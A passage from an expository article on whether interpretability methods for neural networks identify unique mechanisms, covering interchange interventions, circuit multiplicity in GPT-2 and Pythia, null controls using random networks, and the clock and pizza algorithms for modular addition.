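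L is low exactly when the two inputs differ, and R is at its highest exactly when they differ. Under one consistent labelling, the output reverses L and ignores R, while under another it copies R and ignores L. Both labellings fit all four inputs but differ on which neuron the output uses, and it may use both. Changing L while holding R fixed would help determine this, but consistency depends only on the values the network reaches without intervention.

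### Computing interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a stricter test because it includes changes of this kind. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, with the neurons matched to a variable set to their values on another input, the source, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. For N possible inputs,

IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s [network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s)]

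where b is the base, s is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to work through an example. With inputs A and B, let

h₁ = max(0, A + B)

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

and count any output above 0.5 as a 1. This computes XOR. The proposed algorithm is P = A OR B, Q = A AND B, answer = P AND NOT Q, with P matched to h₁ and Q to h₂. Four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. These are the network's outputs when h₁ comes from the source:

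| Base | Source 0,0 | Source 0,1 | Source 1,0 | Source 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm predicts a 1 whenever the source contains at least one 1 and the base isn't 1,1. All 16 outputs match its predictions, so the IIA for P is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for Q.

The other XOR algorithm uses P′ = (NOT A) AND B, Q′ = A AND (NOT B), and answer = P′ OR Q′. Matching P′ to h₁ gives agreement on only 10 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.625. The match fails because h₁ depends on the sum of the inputs, which is the same for 0,1 and 1,0.

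A subtler rival explanation keeps P and Q but makes the answer 1 when they differ. On ordinary inputs it gives the same answers as P AND NOT Q, because P is never 0 while Q is 1, so checking that the mapping is consistent on those inputs would not rule it out. Swapping h₁ from 0,0 into a run on 1,1 makes P 0 and Q 1. The rival then predicts 1, but the network outputs −2, and the rival's IIA falls to 15/16.

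### Redundancy and contradiction

A count of explanations combines cases with very different consequences for anyone who wants to know how a network works.

Some of these explanations describe the same mechanism. In the example above, someone could match h₁ to "neither input is 1" instead of "at least one input is 1", reverse its values, and rewrite the formula to suit. The IIA would still be 1, and no experiment could distinguish the two versions, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on the network with neurons L and R, and only four fitted perfectly. Two of these use the same neurons and differ only in this way. The other two contain superfluous steps, such as computing XOR and then checking again that at least one input is 1. The four formulas therefore have more in common than their number suggests.

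A network can also have redundant mechanisms. If two pathways can each do a task, an account of either one may be correct unless it claims to describe the only one. A researcher can test for redundancy by removing each pathway separately and then both together. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a partial example, since they mostly take over when the main name movers are missing.

The two labellings of L and R contradict each other because they predict different results if someone changes L alone. Yet both pass the consistency test, and in the notation used earlier, the evidence E is equally probable under H and H′. The tests fail to distinguish an account of the whole from its rival only when the two contradict each other and make the evidence equally probable.

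More data may or may not help. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, express this with a quantity D*, the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish a true claim, with a chance of at most α of asserting a false one, needs on average at least

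log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is about 30. For the labellings of L and R, D* is zero while a researcher only supplies inputs and records activations, and becomes positive when she changes L alone.

He and colleagues also built two networks, one with feedback and one a simple chain without it, whose outputs had identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit was expected to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Identifiability therefore depends on which experiments people run, as well as on the network.

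### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search while increasing the hidden layers from two neurons each to five. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. They don't say how many of the extra explanations were real contradictions, and a larger network would have more relabellings and redundant pathways anyway.

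Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but each remaining circuit had so many more labellings that the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

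The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched the last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit to break ties still left more than one explanation.

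### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

It is harder to tell whether this happens in language models, because a search can find only some of the alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 for the indirect object task, then searched for another with a penalty on every connection it shared with the first. Each circuit had to do the task with all other connections set to zero.

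The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections. The team then found 20 good circuits for the task, and also one with just three connections. None of those three was essential, since the search still found good circuits when the team excluded any one of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model is redundant in normal operation, and that this differs from having backups that activate after damage. Their own figures cast some doubt on this. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the model's accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names. A second pathway that normally does the same job should have kept the model working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second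 circuit works only when everything that would interfere with it is switched off. The search could choose freely among more than 32,000 connections, so it may have assembled a circuit that can do the task but that the model doesn't ordinarily use, much like the dormant pathways Makelov and colleagues described.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied what structural differences between circuits mean. They used a simple copying task in which the model is given five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from all four as a control. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automated circuit search three times in each of five Pythia models, with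 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from running the search again on new examples. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of the connections found in either, while two from the same band shared only 38.5%.

The team then tested whether connections found in only one band were especially useful for that band. In the largest model, adding one band's connections to the core common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Connections specific to rare words should have helped much less with common ones. A core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Results from swapping internal states between bands also suggested that the bands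 share a computation.

To check that these tests could have found a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected this difference. So although the circuits were far from unique, the tests could distinguish between two accounts of the overall mechanism, and their results favoured one copying mechanism over separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

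The result also depended on testing individual connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Doing this raised the accuracy of the common core in the largest model by 85 percentage points, because it restored connections that the search had left out. Scoring a circuit this way can therefore hide gaps in its list of connections.

### Would two analysts give the same account?

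Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. The study varied seven of the analyst's choices on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, including the search method, the ablation, the score and the prompts, using only options from published software.

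This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it was mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of them. The next most common, a small circuit mainly in late layers, came from 28.5%.

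These two statements may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A circuit of ten connections might keep only the strongest ones near the output, while a circuit of 10,000 also includes the earlier components that feed into them. Both could be accurate descriptions of one mechanism at different levels of detail. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The 27.1% figure is a better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about location, and it is still high. Some of this disagreement may arise because different ablations measure slightly different things, as Miller and colleagues argued about faithfulness scores.

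### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable. Like Bayat Makou and colleagues, Mahale measured agreement as the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, indirect objects |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of examples | Seven choices by the analyst |
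| Average accuracy of circuits | 88–96%, except in the smallest model | 51–95%, depending on circuit size |
| Agreement between circuits | 78–93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

Mahale corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every size, so knowing where one circuit failed was almost no help in predicting where another would.

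The gap between 60% and 78–93% is less meaningful than it looks. In the Pythia study, the circuits were right 88% of the time on average in one model and 96% in another. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of prompts in the first model (0.88² + 0.12²) and about 92% in the second (0.96² + 0.04²), so the reported agreement is roughly what chance would produce at those accuracies. The case for a shared mechanism in Pythia therefore rests on the transfer tests and the swaps of internal states.

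Mahale's low kappa doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, either. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits did no better than guessing. Just over half of the circuits had qualified on comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does. A circuit can score well on this without being able to do the task by itself. Accurate circuits that share a mechanism could also make unrelated errors. If each search leaves out different minor connections, each circuit will fail on the prompts that need them.

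The two studies are therefore compatible on most points. Circuits for copying, found with a single, reasonably accurate method, varied a lot in structure but seemed to contain the same mechanism. Circuits for indirect objects, found with many methods, some of them weak, varied in structure, location and errors. Nobody yet knows whether accurate circuits from different methods would contradict each other. One could find out by testing only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid with transfer and interchange interventions.

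### When a model is easy to sway

Researchers at the company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and could test every subset of a 12-neuron group, since there are only 4,096.

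In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held on new questions, so the demonstration was successful by the usual standards. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. Like unit D in the toy network, these neurons supplied something the answer depended on, with no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Someone who saw only the results of zeroing them might well have called them capital-city neurons.

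The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz patched in activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models, patching 12 selected neurons usually changed the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, and patching random neurons never did. A few of these neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone.

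These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more. This is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, but we would expect it from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 when patched, and the effects add up. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons will reverse it, so the 12 can be split into four separate groups that each change the answer. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so separate subsets that each change an answer are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

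### The same behaviour in different networks

Even a complete and correct account of one network may not apply to another that behaves identically. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then swapped the activations of every set of hidden units between inputs to find the smallest set that changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

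These mechanisms are in different networks, so they aren't rival explanations of the same network. But they are evidence against inferring a network's parts from its task. An interpreter who knew only that a network tracked odd and even numbers couldn't have deduced how many units carried the answer.

The team also tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential attention heads in GPT-2 small, and did the same in five models with the same design but different random starting weights. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer to the indirect object task, and the other models needed two. When the team searched pairs among all 144 heads, exactly one pair was enough in each of those five models. So a circuit can be unique if the question is narrow enough. This question was much narrower than the one Wang and colleagues answered with 26 heads, because the rest of the model stayed intact and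 the swaps affected only the last word of the prompt. The tests also didn't determine what the heads do.

The numbers are sensitive to the cutoff. With a 95% cutoff, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. In one recurrent network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three during training because the best set of three crossed the 90% cutoff. So a difference in circuit size can reflect a small change in a score.

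Testing many sets on the same few prompts can also lead to double dipping. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, taking the scores at face value gave a false success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

He and colleagues distinguish showing that some small set of heads suffices, which takes one example, from showing that no smaller set does, which requires ruling out every smaller set. In larger language models, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Showing that a circuit is the only one of its size would require a similar search through the other sets of that size. For a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, that means checking more than 10²⁸ sets.

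## Controls: what the methods find in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can't check 10²⁸ sets of heads, but they can test whether a method produces explanations too easily by running the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and seeing whether they find it anyway. This null control lets them estimate P(E | H′) for one rival hypothesis, that the method would have given the same result even if the network had learned nothing.

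### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the many small volumes in the brain scan without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a cutoff of p < 0.05, about 500 would pass by chance.

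The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. An early example came from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. These maps could still look plausible after researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

The position paper adds a small demonstration. The team gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. In each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most, then tested whether any of these directions correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some did, with p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, also had some success.

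The Bonferroni correction can deal with the correlations by dividing the significance cutoff by the number of tests. If the team had tested 20 directions in each of 12 layers, about 12 of the 240 tests would pass a cutoff of p < 0.05 by chance. With the correction, a correlation would need p < 0.0002 to count. The team doesn't expect their weak correlations to remain significant after a correction of this kind.

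No such correction will remove an effect that is real but has nothing to do with learning. A random network still produces different activations for "excellent" and "awful", and a probe can learn from labelled reviews which activations go with which rating. The team therefore repeated the experiment with 1,000 sentences and compared a trained BERT with 100 random ones, using this formula:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

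B is the number of random networks, and k is the number of them that do at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, p is below 0.05 only if at most four do at least as well. Researchers have to repeat the whole analysis on each random network, including any search for the best explanation, so that a flexible search helps the trained and random networks equally.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks. Beating guessing was therefore not good evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something, because the gap between the trained and random networks tended to grow in later layers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it.

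The position paper sorts failures of interpretability into four kinds. Estimation error comes from limited data, random seeds, arbitrary settings or uncorrected tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly, as when someone looks for a single neuron that represents something spread across a layer. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the two labellings of neurons L and R in the XOR network. The fourth kind is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, as when they read sentiment from a network's activations and report that the network computes it.

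The random BERT shows both estimation error and this mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null controls can deal with much of the mismatch. Neither approach solves non-identifiability, which the position paper treats as the deeper problem.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often trust an SAE because the entries in its dictionary make sense to people. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this is a good reason. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

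- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- a model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, left in place
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word looked the same twice

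They automatically scored 100 entries from each SAE. For each entry, a language model wrote an explanation based on passages where the entry was active. It then used the explanation to judge whether the right words were marked in a set of passages. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks with broadly similar accuracy. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

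The entries from the random and trained networks were different. In random networks, they mostly responded to one word or part of a word, such as "papers" or "trainers". One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the language model explained it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained network, an entry in the eighth layer responded to words in phrases about economic development.

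Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an entry's total activation that falls on word i. An entry that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but was generally lower in the random ones. Entropy alone can't measure quality, because the control also had high entropy even though its entries were close to meaningless. The trained network differed in that some of its entries responded to many different words and still matched their explanations.

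Two earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, the automatic scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, which is compatible with the new results because the gap was also larger in the small Pythia models. In the other, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare, which suits a method that looks for rarely active features, while useful chess concepts need not be rare. If so, a method that passes a null control on one kind of data may fail it on another.

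The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title describes the findings better because it is about a flaw in the metrics rather than the SAEs. The paper explicitly does not claim that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained networks.

### Structure that random networks inherit

A defender of SAEs could object that these labels are correct. The entry for "papers" does respond to "papers", because random networks preserve much of the structure of their inputs.

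Suppose that a list z says which concepts are present in a text, with nearly every item equal to 0. A matrix D turns it into a vector of activations by adding up one direction for each concept that is present:

x = Dz

If a random layer then multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts still combine to produce the activations, so an SAE may be able to find them. A transformer preserves even more of this structure, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the original embedding remains part of the sum. The non-linear step in a random MLP doesn't necessarily destroy the structure. When Heap and colleagues passed ordinary word vectors through a random MLP, SAEs could describe the results more compactly than the original vectors. They accept that an SAE might accurately describe the simple computation that a random network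 performs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that this is why researchers should compare trained networks with random ones. Comparing them only with guessing doesn't separate what the network computes from what was already in its input. The relevant quantity is how much the trained network adds. For example, the paper uses probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from BERT's activations. The layers seemed to contain a lot of this information when judged against a simple baseline, but only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, much of which comes directly from the words.

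This is a good reply when the claim is about what a network learned to compute. But a label can fail a null control and still be true. In the toy network, unit A may well detect "Nobel", even though a probe could find that word just as easily in a random network. Unlike the random network, the trained one uses A to produce "Prize", which a researcher can check by changing A and looking at the output.

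### Aligning an algorithm with almost any network

Probes and automatic scores rely on observation, while interchange interventions change a network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory behind these interventions, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the interventions give little protection against such stories if researchers can translate between the network and the algorithm however they like.

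The translation is an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. Researchers assign some of these numbers to a variable in the algorithm, swap them between inputs, and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used, normally allows only linear maps such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues removed that limit. They proved that a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

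1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, φ carries out the algorithm's computation. Because of the second condition, a layer's activations identify the input, so they contain enough information to calculate any variable in any algorithm. Suppose the four inputs to an XOR network are numbered, with 0,0 as 1 and 1,1 as 4. φ can rewrite the activations for input 1 as (1, 1) and those for input 4 as (4, 4), where the first number in each pair is the variable P. Swapping P from input 1 into a run on input 4 gives (1, 4).

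This pair never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can turn it back into any activations not already in use. The third condition ensures that some of these make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are enough of them for every possible swap, because there are only countably many swaps and uncountably many such activations.

In the earlier XOR example, one rival algorithm gave the right answer on every ordinary input but failed when P came from 0,0 and the rest from 1,1. An unrestricted map φ would make the algorithm pass this case too, by sending that one combination to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. A perfect IIA would then reflect a lookup table inside φ, not how the network computes XOR.

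The fifth condition of this theorem requires a network that solves the task, and a random network generally doesn't, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* isn't quite right to describe the theorem as a proof about random networks. The evidence about random networks comes from experiments in which Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible neural network to serve as φ.

One experiment used a version of the indirect object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. If the sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave something away, the algorithm picks Juana as the recipient. The Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task in training, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. Yet the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on randomly initialised models of all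 four sizes.

The team also followed the largest of these models through training. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage, including before training. Linear maps aligned it well only as its performance improved.

In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but the difference disappeared with a non-linear map. The difference may therefore be due more to the map than to the network. From the linear results alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that the network no longer kept the relevant variables separate in the third layer.

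A map that exists in theory can still be hard to find. One algorithm for this smaller task had an IIA of only about 50% with every type of map. The non-linear map could fit more than 99% of 1,000 training examples, but not the full training set of 1.28 million. It probably lacked the capacity to store such a complicated lookup table.

The paper's appendix contains the most useful experiment for anyone designing a control. In the main experiment on names, none of the test sentences had appeared in φ's training data, but the names in them could have. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the largest model using only new names. They could no longer find a map that worked on the random network, but on the trained network the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. So the earlier success on random networks may have depended on names that φ had already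 seen.

This weakens the paper's claim that causal abstraction is "vacuous" without limits on the map. The claim is right that a perfect map exists, but a map that has to work on new names can fail. The test covered only one task and one model size, and is worth repeating with new sentence structures as well.

Another option is to allow only linear maps. This makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that the network represents information linearly, so a good result isn't independent evidence for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues find the linear view intuitively attractive because linear maps followed the model's progress in training, but they admit they can't justify the intuition formally. In some cases a linear map had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

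### Choosing a control

Random weights are not the only option. The position paper lists several other ways to build a null control, and each suits a different question:

| Change | Question |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Could the architecture and the input produce this result without learning? |
| Randomise everything except the embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
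| Reinitialise one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Does the result depend on these particular neurons? |
| Use a partly trained network | Did the result appear before the network could do the task? |
| Shuffle the labels | Could the analysis find this pattern by chance? |

The choice of control can change the conclusion. A third experiment in the position paper used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, with activations from Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, far more than guessing would. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers were clearly better than the random ones, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

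The embeddings are also a product of training. If the team had randomised them too, the difference between the trained and randomised networks would have included everything in the embeddings as well as what the layers added. That comparison could fairly show whether Pythia learned geography, but it would be a poor test of whether its layers compute where places are.

A control can also fail to test the claim it is used for. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its neurons, so rotation is a good control for the claim that a particular neuron detects curves. It can't test the claim that the layer contains information about curves, because rotation loses no information and an ordinary linear probe should do equally well before and after.

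A random network can also be a poor control because it differs from the trained network in ways unrelated to meaningful features. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of the same scale as the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than networks from the start of training did. They suspect this is because weights change in size during training. Anyone who compares a trained network only with its starting point may mistake this change of scale for a sign of meaningful features.

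The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave out a control. Researchers can run many interpretability methods on random weights or rotated activations without retraining the network under study. Twenty random networks are enough in principle for a result at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The position paper exempts exploratory research, where the aim is only to find hypotheses worth testing.

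### What a network can learn and still be misread

If a method finds a mechanism in the trained network but not in suitable random networks, training probably produced whatever the method detected. This rules out the explanation that the architecture and the input were enough to produce the finding. It doesn't distinguish between explanations that both involve learning.

In the toy network, randomizing the weights would remove the behaviour whether unit A detects "Nobel" or any capital letter. The control gives a researcher confidence that she is studying something the network learned, but it doesn't help her choose between the two labels, because the likelihood ratio between them is still 1.

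The same applies to circuits. The position paper gives the example of a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two units that both copy it:

A = X, B = X, output = A OR B

A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. All three would do better than a typical random network. Choosing the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it leaves A and B tied and discards the circuit with both, which is the only complete account.

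Intervening on one unit can distinguish them. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. These two experiments are enough to find the complete circuit, but only because she already knows which units to test. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active on only some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

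## Rival explanations and proofs in small trained networks

In the network with two copying units, the researcher found the complete circuit because she already knew which units to test. In practice, that knowledge often comes from a rival explanation. Researchers can then look for a measurement that would differ depending on which explanation is right. This happened twice with small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Researchers could read every weight and run every possible input, but they still disagreed about how the networks worked.

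### Adding numbers on a circle

In addition modulo P, the numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered these correctly but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

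The team's explanation is that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. It turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/P is a frequency, and the whole number k determines how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
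3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.
4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the results, with a weight αₖ on each:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Take a = 3 and b = 5 modulo 7, with the single frequency w = 2π/7:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

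The right answer leads by 0.38. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answers would score about 0.998 at any single frequency, against 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. Using several frequencies is safer, because two answers that are close at one frequency are usually further apart at another. In the example, adding the frequency 4π/7 increases the lead to 1.6. The trained network relied on five frequencies.

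Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this at every stage. The weights that encode the input numbers had only six frequencies of significant size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The cosines and sines of w(a + b) that the explanation predicts explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations along the directions that the final weights read. The formula above explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the others slightly improved its performance.

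Replacing the network's scores with the formula also cut the test loss to about a fifth of its original value. This is weak evidence that the network uses the formula, because any formula that picks the right answer by a wide margin will have a low loss.

The explanation also helped make sense of grokking. When the team kept only the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network, the loss improved steadily before the jump in accuracy, so the circuit seems to have formed gradually. Barez and colleagues describe a later account in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete under a penalty on large weights. This account predicted that networks could also lose a general solution or acquire only part of one, and experiments confirmed both. The predictions could have failed, so their success is good evidence that a general circuit exists, although they don't depend on exactly how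 that circuit adds.

### Clock or pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to give the inputs equal weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the standard one seemed to use the clock.

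Zhong and colleagues called the other algorithm the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The score for each answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks as the two points move towards opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre. These are the scores for the right answer on four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, at w = 2π/7:

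| Inputs | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms get every pair right, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Much of the evidence that Nanda and colleagues collected can't either, because a pizza network also has circles at a few frequencies, and removing those frequencies would ruin its performance too. In terms of the likelihood test, these results are about as probable under either explanation.

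Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that would differ between the two algorithms. The pizza uses only the midpoint, so a small change to either input's point should have the same effect on the output. The clock multiplies the inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The effects of changing each input had an average similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard one. This is evidence against the clock in the fixed-attention network, but some of the symmetry was presumably built in, since fixed attention treats the inputs equally.

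They also measured whether the right answer's score depended on the difference a − b, using a ratio they call distance irrelevance:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

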